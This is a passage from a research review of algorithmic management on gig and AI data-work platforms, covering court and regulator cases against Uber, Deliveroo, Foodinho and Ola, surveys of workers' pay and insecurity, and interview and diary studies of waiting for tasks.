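In the British records, by contrast, drivers whose hourly pay did not fall tended to accept slightly more offers than those whose pay fell. This does not support the idea that Uber has a rule of offering less to drivers who accept more.

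Drivers have tried a more direct test by putting several phones side by side with the app open. According to the San Francisco Public Press, the app offered them the same ride at different fares. This is evidence that offers can differ between drivers, but the reason is unclear. The software might have used their past behaviour or tested prices at random. Small differences in timing could also matter. When Consumer Reports compared passengers' prices, Uber objected that trips requested minutes apart were not the same trip.

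Pay probably varies more between Uber drivers than under published rates, but it is unproven that Uber sets fares according to what each driver will accept. A convincing test would need the full list of offers, including rejected ones, for many drivers who could have taken the same trip at the same moment. Uber would have these records, but no one outside the company has obtained them.

### How Deliveroo ranked riders in Italy

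An Italian court case showed more clearly how an algorithm used workers' records to decide who got work. Until November 2020, Deliveroo's riders in Italy booked shifts a week ahead. The booking calendar opened on Mondays at 11 a.m. for riders with the best scores, at 3 p.m. for the next group and at 5 p.m. for everyone else, who chose from the shifts that were left.

Deliveroo's software calculated the scores from two records:

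- **Reliability** fell when a rider booked a shift and did not log in, or cancelled less than 24 hours before it.
- **Participation** rose when a rider worked at the busiest times, on Friday, Saturday and Sunday evenings.

Three unions argued that the reliability score penalised riders for striking. In its order of 31 December 2020, the Bologna labour court agreed that the system was indirectly discriminatory, meaning that it applied the same rule to everyone but put a protected group at a disadvantage. Riders lost points for missing a shift whether they had gone on strike, fallen ill, cared for a sick child or overslept.

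Deliveroo had made exceptions for accidents at work and faults in the app. The court took this as evidence that the company could have allowed for other good reasons but had chosen not to. It ordered Deliveroo to pay the unions €50,000 and publicise the decision. The company had abandoned the booking system nearly two months earlier, so the order did not change how riders got shifts.

The case establishes how the ranking worked, but not how much money anyone lost. The court did not need that figure, because discrimination law also covers rules that could put people at a disadvantage. The study of Platform X's priority rule did measure a pay gap, but the researchers never saw the drivers' scores.

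### Inspections by the Italian data protection authority

Italy's data protection authority can inspect companies without waiting for a worker to sue. In 2019 it inspected Deliveroo and Foodinho, the Italian arm of the Spanish delivery company Glovo. In its 2021 decisions, the authority described similar systems at the two firms.

Foodinho gave each rider an "excellence score", which determined how early they could book shifts. The score included ratings from customers and restaurants, work at busy times and completed deliveries. Riders who turned orders down or were slow to accept them could lose priority, which could leave them with fewer shifts in which to raise their score.

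In June 2021, the authority found that Foodinho had not properly explained the system to its roughly 19,000 riders and had given them no adequate way to challenge a result or have a person review it. It fined the company €2.6 million. It also told Foodinho to prevent unfair use of customer ratings and to check that its data were accurate and relevant, since they included a location reading every 15 seconds and the battery level of a rider's phone.

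In July 2021 the authority fined Deliveroo €2.5 million in a decision covering about 8,000 riders. The decision dealt with both the abandoned booking system and the software that assigned individual orders, which used riders' locations and vehicle types. The app recorded locations every 12 seconds, and the company kept route details for six months. The authority found that Deliveroo had not clearly explained how it used this data to assign work.

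A Milan court annulled Foodinho's 2021 fine, but Italy's Court of Cassation overturned that judgment in September 2023. Two months later, a court in Palermo found the excellence score discriminatory in a case brought by unions.

The authority opened another investigation after a young Glovo rider died in a road accident in Florence in 2022 and the company sent an automatic message closing the rider's account. In November 2024 the authority fined Foodinho €5 million. It again found that the company, which by then had more than 35,000 riders, used automated systems to score them and assign orders without the required safeguards. It also banned Foodinho from using facial recognition to check riders' identities and told it to have trained staff review the algorithms' effects.

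Two investigations three years apart found similar failings, which suggests that a fine and an order to explain a ranking do not reliably change the ranking. The decisions contain no before-and-after estimate of hourly pay.

### Uber and Ola in the Amsterdam courts

UK drivers sued Uber in Amsterdam, where its European business is based. Their union said the company kept hidden profiles of drivers, with labels such as "negative attitude" and "late arrival/missed ETA" (Fortune, 2020). A similar case concerned Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company that then operated in Britain.

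A lower court rejected much of what the drivers asked for in 2021. On 4 April 2023, Amsterdam's Court of Appeal ruled largely in their favour in three judgments:

| Case | What the software used or did | What the court ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, access to data | Matched groups of nearby drivers and passengers, calculated fares and kept ratings and profiles | Explain the main factors in these automated decisions and their role |
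| Ola, access to data | Gave drivers an "earnings profile" and a "fraud probability score", which fed into the allocation of work | Disclose the profiles and explain how the company used them |
| Uber, closed accounts | Flagged drivers for suspected fraud | Explain the decisions to the drivers |

The main dispute over dispatch was whether being matched with one trip rather than another affects a driver enough for the law to apply. One trip makes little difference, but the matching software assigns every trip a driver receives and so largely determines the driver's income. The court accepted that the software's effect was significant.

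Uber and Ola also argued that an explanation would reveal trade secrets and help people cheat. The court did not accept this as a reason to withhold everything. It required the companies to tell drivers enough to understand the decisions and check whether they were lawful, but not to publish their code.

In the case about closed accounts, Uber said its staff had reviewed the fraud flags, but the court considered their role little more than symbolic. Losing an account affected drivers much more than a low place in the queue, because it ended their access to Uber's work.

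The judgments established a right to an explanation of dispatch, but they produced no public description detailed enough to calculate how dispatch affected anyone's pay. In October 2023, an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to give drivers the required explanations of its decisions. Ola closed its British business in 2024.

### The €825 million fine

Another case began with Brahim Ben Ali, a driver from near Lille who wanted to know why others earned more. He told Swissinfo (*‘I’ll be AI’s worst nightmare’*) that Uber refused requests for data or met them only in part, and that it cut off his account in 2019 after protests. In 2020 a French human rights group complained to CNIL, the country's data regulator, on behalf of more than 170 drivers (CNIL, *Automated decisions*, 2026). CNIL passed the case to its Dutch counterpart.

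The Dutch authority fined Uber €10 million in January 2024, partly because the company had made it unnecessarily difficult to request data. In August 2026 the authority fined Uber another €824,990,000, which Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, describes as the second-largest penalty so far under the European data protection law.

The larger fine concerns the years 2018 to 2022. According to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), Uber's systems could automatically suspend drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. Ratings that stayed low could lead to permanent removal. The authority found that Uber had neither informed drivers properly nor provided adequate human review.

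Uber said it would appeal and that its policies include human reviews. Gilbert (2026), in *Uber hit with €825m fine by Dutch data protection authority*, reports that the company described the practices as historic. The size of the fine is weak evidence of how many suspensions were mistaken, because the authority penalised the way Uber made the decisions. Some of the suspended drivers may have committed fraud.

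### The 2026 claim over pay and dispatch

A collective action over individually set pay began in the Amsterdam courts in September 2026. TaxiPoint's *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* (2026) reports that Worker Info Exchange International filed it on behalf of drivers in seven countries. The group argues that Uber's pay and dispatch systems make unlawful automated decisions, and wants compensation and an end to the alleged harm.

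Oxera, an economics consultancy commissioned by the claimants, estimated that affected UK drivers had lost an average of £5,300 a year since 2021 and that their real hourly pay had fallen by £3.44. For the Netherlands, the figures were €7,500 a year since 2022 and €7.15 an hour.

The British hourly figure is close to the £3.14 fall that Binns and colleagues found, but the two findings are not independent, because both rely at least partly on drivers' data and on work with the same campaign. A fall in pay also does not prove that the algorithm caused it. *Gig Companies Are Using Your Data* (Sheera, 2026) reports a much higher earlier estimate from Worker Info Exchange of £1.2 billion for the year to March 2025, which would be £12,000 for each of about 100,000 drivers.

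Both sides have money at stake. According to Worker Info Exchange International's *Has Uber’s dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?*, an outside investor is funding the case in return for up to 25% of any compensation. Uber argues that flexible prices help drivers. Its page about the UK change reports 500,000 more trips outside London and fewer unanswered requests. But more trips need not raise hourly pay if new drivers can join freely and share the work.

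The case could produce better evidence than either side has published. To decide whether the software caused the losses, the court may need to know what drivers would have earned under the old rates and how Uber chose which offers to send them.

### Old systems and new requests

Companies have often changed an algorithm by the time a court or regulator describes it. Deliveroo had dropped its shift ranking before the Bologna decision, and the €825 million fine covers practices that ended or changed years earlier. Court decisions and regulators' findings are therefore good evidence of what platforms have been willing to build, but not of how they allocate work in late 2026.

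The cases also come from places where workers had help from a union, a lawyer or a campaign group. Micro-task workers rarely have such help, and they are scattered across many countries. Their platforms use some of the same inputs as the platforms in these cases, including accuracy scores, past performance and suspected cheating, and can also cut off a worker's income. But a court's finding about Deliveroo cannot show that Outlier or Mercor treats absences as Deliveroo did.

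Crowdworkers in Europe could request their own data and pool it, as the drivers did. To measure the effect of allocation, researchers would need more than each person's completed tasks and payments. They would also need to know which tasks the person could see, when those tasks appeared, how long the person was available and which offers they turned down.

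## Surveys: pay, insecurity and wellbeing among platform workers

Researchers have to ask workers whether they can pay the rent, sleep badly or enjoy the job, because even complete platform records would not show this. Surveys of online workers have mostly covered financial insecurity, and some have also covered stress, sleep, loneliness and autonomy (control over when and how to work). Evidence on job satisfaction is mostly indirect, such as whether workers take pride in the work or plan to quit.

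### Who took part in the recent surveys

Three recent surveys cover people who do data work for AI. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (September 2025), by the advocacy group TechEquity and AWU-CWA, a union for staff and contractors of Google's parent company, covers the United States. *Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, 2025) covers workers on two micro-task platforms. Fairwork (2025), a research project based in Oxford and Berlin, surveyed workers around the world for its latest ratings of online platforms.

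| | United States | Egypt | Fairwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 160 | 639 | 776, in 100 countries |
| Dates | April to July 2025 | May to September 2024 | February 2024 to January 2025 |
| Recruitment | Social media and worker networks | Tasks on Microworkers and Clickworker | Mostly through the platforms it rated |
| Type of work | Mainly hourly jobs with contractors such as Telus and GlobalLogic | Micro-tasks | Micro-tasks, freelance work and translation |

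Only about a fifth of the US respondents were independent contractors, like workers on Outlier. The rest were hourly employees, so the US figures are more representative of AI data work in general than of piece-rate tasks.

### Pay and whether it covers the bills

Among the US respondents, median pay was $15 an hour and the median amount of paid work was 29 hours a week. Someone working those hours at that pay would earn $22,620 over 52 weeks.

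Independent contractors reported a median of $20.50 an hour, close to the $21.00 of full-time employees and well above the $14.60 of part-time employees. But only 21 contractors gave a wage. Contractors also did more unpaid work, and 56% of the contractors received no pay for training time, compared with 10% of full-time employees. Across the whole survey, 53% of respondents received no pay for the tests they took to qualify for jobs.

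AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that 63% of respondents often worried about meeting their financial responsibilities and that 25% relied on public assistance, mainly for food and healthcare. They also report that 22% had been homeless at some point because they could not afford to move or could not find affordable housing. The survey does not show whether this happened before or after they started data work.

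Egyptian workers earned an average of $58.76 a month from platforms, when the national minimum wage was about $147 a month. The gap comes mainly from short hours. They averaged 12.3 hours a week at $1.22 an hour, while the minimum wage is equivalent to about $0.85 an hour for a 40-hour week. Nearly half had another job, so some may not have wanted more hours. Even so, three-quarters said they depended on platforms to pay their bills, and 83% gave financial necessity as their main reason for the work.

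A few high earners pull up the Egyptian average. In the month before the survey, 49% of respondents made less than $30 and 4% made more than $300.

Income also appeared to vary widely from month to month. Raymond and colleagues calculated how much each person's earnings varied over three months, counting any missing month as zero. The largest group fell into the most volatile category, but that category would also include someone who earned a steady $30 a month and reported only one month.

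In Fairwork's survey, 58% of workers said online platforms were their main source of income, but only 35% felt secure about those earnings all or most of the time. Of the workers surveyed, 38% had been paid late and 31% had at some point not been paid.

The last figure is consistent with requesters refusing to pay for only a small share of work. In the Mechanical Turk logs, they rejected only 0.6% of tasks with a known outcome. If rejections were random, a worker who did 129 tasks, the median in those logs, would have a 54% chance of at least one rejection.

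### Comparing with 2018

The International Labour Organization published an earlier survey of 3,500 crowdworkers in 75 countries in 2018. According to Raymond and colleagues' summary, workers earned an average of $4.43 an hour and spent 18.6 hours a week on platforms. Platforms were the main source of income for 32% of them, and 36% worked seven days a week, compared with 15% in the Egyptian survey.

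These figures cannot show whether conditions have improved or worsened. Raymond and colleagues describe hourly rates as "frozen", but they have no earlier figure for Egypt alone. They also give $4.43 as the average both for all countries and for developing countries. Fairwork's 58% is far above the 32% from 2018, but Fairwork included freelance and translation platforms, where full-time work may be more common.

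### Waiting for tasks

In the US survey, 66% of workers spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they received pay when no tasks were available.

Someone paid for 29 hours a week at $15 an hour earns $435. Three unpaid hours of waiting would lower effective pay to $13.59 an hour, and eight would lower it to $11.76. The published results do not show whether the people who waited longest were also the ones who went unpaid.

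Only 22 respondents had ever worked out their effective hourly pay. Of these, 73% believed they had earned less than the minimum wage for some period. People who suspect they are underpaid are probably more likely to do the calculation, so this percentage may not apply to the other respondents.

In Egypt, 51% of women and 38% of men checked for new work more than once a day. Women were also about twice as likely to have no other job (21% compared with 10%), which may explain why they checked more often.

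Fairwork asked 448 workers which right mattered most to them. A third chose earning at least the local minimum wage, 18% chose payment for all completed work and 10% chose measures to reduce unpaid labour.

Remotasks, a data-labelling platform, now pays for the time workers spend loading and reviewing tasks before they start labelling. It also limits how many tasks one person can claim, so that others can take the rest sooner. Of the 16 platforms Fairwork assessed, nine earned its point for limiting insecurity and overwork, and four earned the point for paying most workers at least the local minimum wage.

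Fairwork gives each platform up to ten points, based on documents, managers' evidence and worker surveys, but the ratings do not measure whether these policies worked. Elharefa, an Egyptian freelance platform, went from one point to eight after making 14 changes to its terms, and Fairwork says their effect in practice still needs to be checked. Prolific scored five, Appen three, Remotasks two and Mechanical Turk zero. A zero means Fairwork found too little evidence to award any points, which does not prove that the platform failed every standard.

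The top score rose from five in Fairwork (2023) to eight in 2025, but not every high score reflects a recent improvement. One of the three platforms with eight points, Translated, was new to the list and had already scored eight in a separate 2023 rating of translation platforms.

### Losing access to work

About 31% of the US respondents had been suspended, and 88% of those received no pay during the suspension. When asked whether their employer clearly stated the metrics for remaining in good standing, 14% said the metrics were completely clear, 50% somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear.

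The survey did not count how many suspensions came without an explanation, or how many were mistakes. Some workers may have broken a rule.

Fairwork found that 40% of workers did not know about any appeal process, even though more than half of the platforms had one. Its survey probably understates problems with lost access, because Fairwork recruited respondents mainly through the platforms' own websites, where workers whose accounts had been closed could not answer. Fairwork's 2025 ratings also leave out Outlier and Mercor.

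### Support for mental health

Some data workers read or watch violent and abusive material so that AI systems can learn to recognise it. In the US survey, 70% said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content. Most could opt out or move to another project, but 11% said they would lose their job if they did not sign.

Among respondents, 62% said their employer provided no mental health support. Another 22% had access to therapy by phone or video, 11% had paid "wellness time" and 1% had a time limit on sensitive work. When asked what they would like, 63% chose paid wellness time.

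Task allocation can affect how free workers feel to refuse disturbing material. One Telus worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that opting out might leave them with no tasks. If others face the same choice, a right to refuse does little to help them unless the software assigns them other tasks.

These figures describe the services employers offer and do not show how many workers were unwell. Testing whether algorithmic management harms health requires comparing people who experience more of it with people who experience less.

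### Flexibility and exhaustion in the same job

In *Good Gig, Bad Gig*, Wood, Graham and colleagues (2018) surveyed 679 remote gig workers in Southeast Asia and Sub-Saharan Africa and interviewed 107. They found that algorithmic management tended to give workers a lot of flexibility, autonomy, and varied and complex tasks. It could also lead to low pay, social isolation, irregular hours, lack of sleep and exhaustion.

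These findings are compatible because the same worker could report both having control over their working hours and sleeping badly. Someone who needs the money will choose to stay up at night if requesters post tasks then and other workers take them quickly.

In Egypt, the most common working hours were between 5 and 9 a.m. Some people may have fitted tasks in before another job, and others may have logged on when foreign clients posted work, but the survey did not distinguish between these reasons.

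Flexibility benefits many workers. In the US survey, 34% of respondents reported a disability, and some interviewees said that illness or caring duties kept them from working outside the home. AWU-CWA and TechEquity say respondents valued remote work and flexible hours, and that many wanted to stay if pay and conditions improved, but give no percentages. In Egypt, working from home was also an important motive, after the need for money.

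Flexible hours do not meet every need. Of 42 disabled workers who answered a question about workplace adjustments, only three had one.

Williams, de los Santos and colleagues surveyed 100 crowdworkers in 16 countries for *Data Enrichment Work and AI Labor in Latin America and the Caribbean* and found that they felt pride in their work and respect for it.

### Separating assignment from monitoring

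The clearest comparison of different kinds of algorithmic management comes from a survey of the general workforce. Müller, Danailova and colleagues (2026), in *The association between core functions of algorithmic management and work-related health problems*, analysed telephone interviews from April and May 2022 with 27,242 workers in the European Union, Norway and Iceland. Interviewers contacted a random sample, which avoids many of the problems of recruiting through a platform or a union.

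Interviewers asked workers whether their organisation used digital devices to monitor their work and behaviour, to "automatically allocate tasks, working time, or shifts", or to have third parties rate their performance. Around three in ten said yes to each. They also asked whether work had caused or worsened several health problems in the past year.

Müller and colleagues estimated how each practice was related to each problem while accounting for the other two practices. They also adjusted for age, sex, education, type of employment, country, sector and five sources of stress at work, such as time pressure and bullying. The results are odds ratios, so 1.10 means the odds of having the problem were 10% higher with the practice, and 1.00 means no difference.

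| Health problem | Monitoring | Task allocation | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress, depression or anxiety | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Overall fatigue | 1.12 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Bone, joint or muscle problems | 1.09 | 1.07 | 1.09 |
| Headaches or eyestrain | 1.09 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| Accidents or injuries | 1.14 | 1.04 | 1.04 |

All the results for monitoring are statistically significant. For task allocation and rating, only the links with muscle problems and with headaches or eyestrain are significant.

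About 28% of workers reported stress, depression or anxiety. From that baseline, monitoring would be associated with a rise to around 30%, and task allocation with almost no change. Each additional source of stress at work had an odds ratio of 1.85, which would raise 28% to about 42%.

For stress, depression or anxiety, the 95% range is 1.04 to 1.19 for monitoring and 0.95 to 1.08 for task allocation. These ranges overlap, so monitoring is not clearly worse than task allocation.

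The adjustments may also hide some of the harm. If allocation software puts workers under more time pressure, any resulting stress will count as an effect of time pressure, not of the software. On the other hand, Müller and colleagues did not measure job insecurity. If this software is more common in insecure jobs, the insecurity could explain part of its apparent link with poor health.

The weak result for task allocation may not apply to micro-task platforms. In the survey, 72% of workers had permanent contracts, and most of them presumably were still paid when the software had no work for them, whereas micro-task workers earn nothing when they have no tasks. The survey question also combined tasks with shifts and working time, which could affect people differently.

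### What studies of gig workers add

Zha, Hu and colleagues surveyed 639 gig workers in three waves for *Algorithmic management and gig worker well-being*. More algorithmic management was associated with lower wellbeing, and job insecurity and reduced autonomy appeared to explain at least part of the link. Spreading the questions over time makes it less likely that one bad day will affect every answer, but people who were already unhappy may still have seen the software as more controlling.

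*The Impact of Perceived Algorithmic Control on Gig Workers’ Turnover Intention* found, by contrast, that workers who perceived more algorithmic control were less likely to want to quit, with a correlation of −0.42 on a scale from −1 to 1. They were also more likely to find the platform's algorithmic control useful, with a correlation of 0.55.

One explanation is that people who get plenty of work notice the software and value it, while those who got little had already left. Workers who want to stay also aren't necessarily doing well, since someone with no other source of income may have no plans to quit a stressful job.

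Reviews tend to find harm to workers, but little of the research concerns micro-tasks. *Artificial intelligence-driven work systems and employee burnout* found that monitoring and algorithmic control were generally associated with more burnout or strain, including among delivery riders. The review's three randomised studies all tested AI tools that assist healthcare workers.

Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management*, combined 53 studies with 24,578 participants. People tended to see algorithmic decisions as less fair and to trust them less, though this depended on the type of interaction and how much the algorithm decided. The meta-analysis covers reactions to decisions, so it does not show whether anyone's health or mood got worse.

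Health research also includes few micro-task workers. *What is known about the health of location-based and online web-based digital labour platform workers?* reviewed 40 studies, of which 28 covered only work such as driving and delivery, and five included micro-tasks. Most of the 40 studies questioned people only once, used unrepresentative samples, and had no comparison group.

Better measurement could help distinguish between forms of algorithmic management. Röttgen, Dzaack and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic management*, developed an 11-item questionnaire that measures how far workers think software has taken over different steps of their job. They tested it on 1,005 people in Germany, including platform workers. The questionnaire gives more detail than asking only whether an employer uses the software.

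### Who takes the work and who answers the survey

People already in difficulty may be more likely to take up platform work. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* describes a European survey led by Ter Hoeven, which more than 5,000 people completed as a micro-task. Many were highly educated but had trouble getting ordinary jobs, for example because they were migrants or cared for relatives.

Suppose 20% of all adults are under severe stress, but 40% of people without a job are. If a platform recruits only people without a job and has no effect on their stress, a survey of its workers will still find that 40% are severely stressed. Comparing them with all adults would make it look as if the platform had doubled the rate. It would be fairer to compare their stress with that of other people who were out of work, and ideally with their own stress before they joined.

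Recruiting through a platform creates another problem, because a survey is more likely to reach people who are often online. Suppose 900 people log in for one hour a week and 100 log in for 40. If the survey is open only briefly, its chance of reaching someone is roughly proportional to their hours. The full-time group accounts for 4,000 of the 4,900 weekly hours, so it would supply about 82% of the answers despite being 10% of the workforce. The survey would then greatly overstate how many workers depend on the platform for a living.

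Surveys run outside the platforms have different sampling biases. AWU-CWA and TechEquity tested their questions on union members and circulated the survey through worker networks, which probably reached more people with complaints. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) describes a survey of Kenyan data workers sent through a messaging channel run by a workers' collective. Such channels can reach people whose accounts a platform has suspended, but they probably miss casual workers who have never looked for support.

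Both approaches tend to miss workers who gave up early. Fairwork accepted only people with at least a month on a platform, and the median US respondent had been with their current employer for one year. If people who dislike unpredictable work leave first, those who remain will seem more satisfied with its flexibility than the full group of people who tried it.

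## Interviews and fieldwork: how workers live with unpredictable task supply

Surveys can measure how many workers wait for tasks or check for them several times a day. To learn why workers do this and how it affects the rest of their lives, researchers have interviewed them, collected their diaries and watched them train and work. One of these studies bears most directly on allocation because it compared platforms that allocated tasks differently.

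### The same freedom on three platforms

Lehdonvirta's *Flexibility in the Gig Economy* draws on about 50 hours of interviews from 2012 and 2013 with 30 workers. All three platforms studied let pieceworkers choose their own hours but allocated tasks differently.

| | Mechanical Turk | MobileWorks | CloudFactory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewees | 10 in the United States | 10 in the Philippines | 10 in Nepal |
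| Who got the tasks | The first to accept them | Workers whom software chose by skill | Any worker below a weekly earnings cap |
| Typical weekly earnings | $14 to $200 | $60 to $100 | $10 to $20 |
| Main problem with time | Constant searching, long hours | Days without tasks | None that stood out |

On Mechanical Turk, most tasks paid the equivalent of $1 to $2 an hour, but a few paid $10 to $20 and were taken quickly. Some workers passed up ordinary tasks to look for these. Suppose a worker can always earn $2 an hour, and a 15-minute survey pays $5. If finding the survey takes an hour, the worker averages $4 an hour, but if it takes three hours, the average is $1.54. The worker cannot know in advance how long the search will take.

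Half of the Mechanical Turk interviewees used extra software, including alerts that sounded when a suitable task appeared. One woman said she had "gotten out of the shower, mid shower, to work". Several people, including some who did not depend on the money, often worked longer than they had planned. A 26-year-old who had lost a job did not look harder for another because Mechanical Turk paid straight away and a job search might take months, and felt ashamed of this.

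MobileWorks used software to assign tasks, so workers did not have to search a list, but this did not help when there were too few tasks. One 31-year-old man, who had left an outsourcing job to work only for MobileWorks, had gone three days without a task. He still had to be at his computer when one arrived, so he ate and slept in front of it and was online for almost 20 hours a day.

CloudFactory usually capped each worker's earnings at about 1,500 rupees ($15) a week, and raised the cap to 3,500 when clients sent more work. The cap left some tasks for everyone, so workers did not have to compete for them or stay on call. The platform also set workers a weekly earnings target, typically 600 rupees, but did not guarantee they would earn it.

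The cap may not be the only reason CloudFactory's workers had few problems. Most of those interviewed were students whose parents supported them, so a slow week did them little harm. The cap itself would have been a problem for anyone who needed a full income, since a junior civil servant in Nepal earned around 2,500 rupees a week.

Lehdonvirta concludes that workers' control over their time depends on how much work is available and how badly they need it. When work is scarce, people who rely on it are constantly on call, even if they are formally free to log off.

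### Planned and actual working days

*Sometimes It’s Like Putting the Track in Front of the Rushing Train* (Lascău, Brumby and colleagues, 2024) uses diaries to give a more exact picture of being on call. The study recruited 19 people in the United States who earned more than half their income from crowdsourcing platforms. Participants marked when they planned to work over the coming week, then recorded what they did every ten minutes for one day. One person did no platform work that day, leaving 18 diaries to analyse.

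| Average | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the working day | 8:06 a.m. | 8:21 a.m. |
| End of the working day | 6:23 p.m. | 7:00 p.m. |
| Time worked, including waiting and searching | 8 h 17 min | 6 h 13 min |
| Separate periods of work | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| Length of each period | 3 h 22 min | 1 h 24 min |

On average, workers spent 1 hour 23 minutes (22%) of their working time waiting and searching. They spent the other 4 hours 50 minutes on tasks, in a day that lasted more than ten and a half hours from start to finish. Waiting time varied so much between people that a few very long waits may account for much of the average.

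These workers worked fewer hours than they intended, while Lehdonvirta's interviewees complained of working more. Both could happen on the same day, because a person can do less paid work than planned and still be at the computer late in the evening.

Lascău and colleagues attribute the lost hours to a lack of suitable tasks. The diaries are consistent with this explanation, but people also tend to plan more work than they end up doing, and the study had no comparison group of home workers with a steady supply of work.

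In a second part of the study, twelve workers recorded their screens for 90 minutes each. They spent an average of 17% of that time waiting and searching for tasks. In quiet periods they browsed the web or watched television shows while monitoring the platform. When tasks arrived, they switched rapidly between them and took no breaks, so the supply of tasks largely determined when they could rest.

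Deadlines restrict workers further. A worker who accepts a task with a 20-minute limit cannot stop to collect a child from school without risking the pay. In *Running Out of Time*, Yin, Suri and Gray attribute much of crowdworkers' lack of flexibility to tight deadlines. In their experiment, giving people more control over their time within a task greatly changed when they worked.

These arrangements benefit requesters, who can get work done whenever they want. Lascău, Gould and colleagues (2022) compared nine platforms in *Crowdworkers’ temporal flexibility is being traded for the convenience of requesters* and found that the platforms strongly favoured features that give requesters flexibility, while making workers' hours less predictable and restricting their paid time.

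### Alerts that interrupt work and rest

Workers who choose tasks from an open list can use software to monitor it. *The Perpetual Work Life of Crowdworkers* (Williams, 2019) describes interviews with 21 people who had worked at least 35 hours a week on Mechanical Turk for six months or more. All of them used tools that searched for tasks and "caught" ones that other workers had returned. Six also had tools that automatically accepted new tasks that met conditions such as a minimum reward.

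The tools saved workers time searching for tasks but created other work. All 21 workers described times when their software had accepted far too many tasks at once. Each worker's queue could hold only 25 tasks, and a full queue stopped the software from accepting better ones. Workers had to interrupt paid work to compare deadlines and rewards and decide which tasks to keep, which could take several minutes.

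Alerts also reached people away from their desks. Some workers checked for tasks in shop queues, during dinner and even at red lights. One woke at 2 a.m., saw an alert for a $20 survey, finished it in 15 minutes and went back to bed. The survey paid the equivalent of $80 an hour, so doing it made sense, but it also gave the worker a reason to check the phone the next night.

Despite the stress, the workers considered the tools irreplaceable. Some welcomed an alert as a break from monotonous work. Others protected their free time, for example by leaving the room or making plans with other people. The four workers who identified most strongly with family life all did this.

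The interviews also help explain why workers returned so many tasks, often within half a minute, which Hara and colleagues could not tell from the activity logs. One of Williams's interviewees accepted tasks before reading them because good ones would otherwise be gone. Workers may therefore have returned some tasks because they had rushed to accept them, not because of bad instructions or broken pages.

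Alert tools probably help individual workers more than they help workers as a group. One of Lehdonvirta's interviewees said the tools had as much as doubled her income, but another pointed out that tasks would disappear even faster if everyone had the tools. Some workers kept their best tools secret for this reason.

### Uneven work and closed accounts

For *'Ghostcrafting AI'*, Rahman and Sultana (2025) interviewed 34 people in Bangladesh between May 2024 and August 2025 and spent almost 60 hours observing training classes. Fifteen of the 34 labelled data, and some used AI-training platforms such as CrowdGen and Toloka. Most also worked on the freelance marketplaces Upwork and Fiverr, where software ranks workers and clients choose among them, so much of the evidence is about ranking rather than task queues.

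At least 14 participants said their workload and income varied from month to month. One of them, Abdullah, had done data entry, labelling and small design jobs for years and rented a desk at a training centre because he had no computer. He also worked part-time at a fuel station for about $90 a month to support a wife and child who lived in another district.

Losing an account can end this income. Twelve participants said automated systems had penalised or banned them without a proper explanation or human review. One had built a chatbot to detect offensive language and uploaded test phrases with the project files. The platform's software flagged the phrases and penalised him, although the client needed the phrases to test the chatbot.

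Some bans followed a real breach of the rules. One man lost his account and $45 after completing a job that turned out to be a student's university assignment. He argued that the platform should have blocked the listing. Another worker moved to Japan, opened a second account when the first stopped working, and lost both. A ban after a move abroad is harsh, but platforms have a reason to allow only one account per person, since workers could use duplicates to get around limits on how many tasks each can take.

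A company can also cut off a whole group of workers. The Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which 19 data workers research conditions at their own workplaces, includes a report by Mophat Okinyi on Remotasks. In March 2024, Remotasks closed thousands of workers' accounts in African countries. Closures on that scale probably had little to do with individual workers' records.

Workers with an empty queue have to guess whether to keep waiting, and may turn down other work in case tasks return. Those whose accounts have been closed at least know they need another source of income, unless they are waiting for the result of an appeal.

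How much a closure hurts workers depends on what other work they can find. Julián Posada's book *Platform Extractivism* (2026) follows Venezuelans who turned to data work during their country's economic collapse and the pandemic. In *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them* (Hendrix, 2026), Posada says he chose Venezuela after a colleague's web traffic analysis showed surprisingly heavy use of data-work platforms there. He argues that the platforms profit from economic crisis, because people with few alternatives accept work on poor terms.

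Posada began collecting data remotely in 2020 and 2021, before chatbots created much of today's demand for AI training. His argument about dependence probably still applies to low-paid data work. It applies less clearly to doctors and lawyers who train AI models, although Posada says gig-style terms are spreading to them too.

### Guessing at hidden rules

Workers who do not know how a platform allocates work develop theories from their own experience. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (Kumar and Narayanan, 2026) describes one such theory, that an app sends fewer orders when a worker is close to earning a bonus. The study covers ride-hailing, delivery and home services in India and draws on interviews with 16 workers and 21 other people, including platform executives and worker advocates.

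The claim about bonuses comes from the second group, who were describing what workers believe. Kumar and Narayanan call the practice "algorithmic cruelty" and discuss it as if it were established, but they had no order records to confirm it.

If a worker needs one more order to earn a $5 bonus, the platform could save $5 by sending that order to someone further from the target. But workers could also suspect this when the app ignores bonuses in assigning orders. If most people reach their eighteenth order of the day just as the dinner rush ends, and the bonus requires twenty, orders will slow down for everyone when many are close to the target. Workers are also more likely to notice and remember a long wait when it could cost them a bonus.

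To test whether the app holds back orders from workers who are close to a bonus, researchers would need a record of every order it offered, including orders that workers refused, along with each worker's location, time online and progress towards the bonus. They could then compare workers waiting in the same area at the same time. If the app holds orders back, workers who need one more order should wait longer than those who need ten, and waits should return to normal once workers earn the bonus.

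Workers close to a bonus might still differ from the others, for example by being more experienced. Giving each worker a random bonus target would solve this, because two workers with the same number of completed orders would then be at different distances from their targets. The same test would work on a micro-task platform that paid a bonus for completing a set number of tasks.

Some of the Indian workers also thought the app gave more work and higher payouts to people who worked longer hours, and they may be partly right. On Platform X, favoured drivers did work longer hours than the rest, but their hourly pay depended more on when they worked than on how long. A driver comparing experiences with colleagues could easily mistake the effect of timing for the effect of long hours.

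Many of the Indian workers also believed that people made the decisions, and named a supervisor, a store manager or "a team in Bangalore". This is partly right, because people write the rules. But a worker who blames the local manager for a lack of orders may be complaining to someone who cannot change it.

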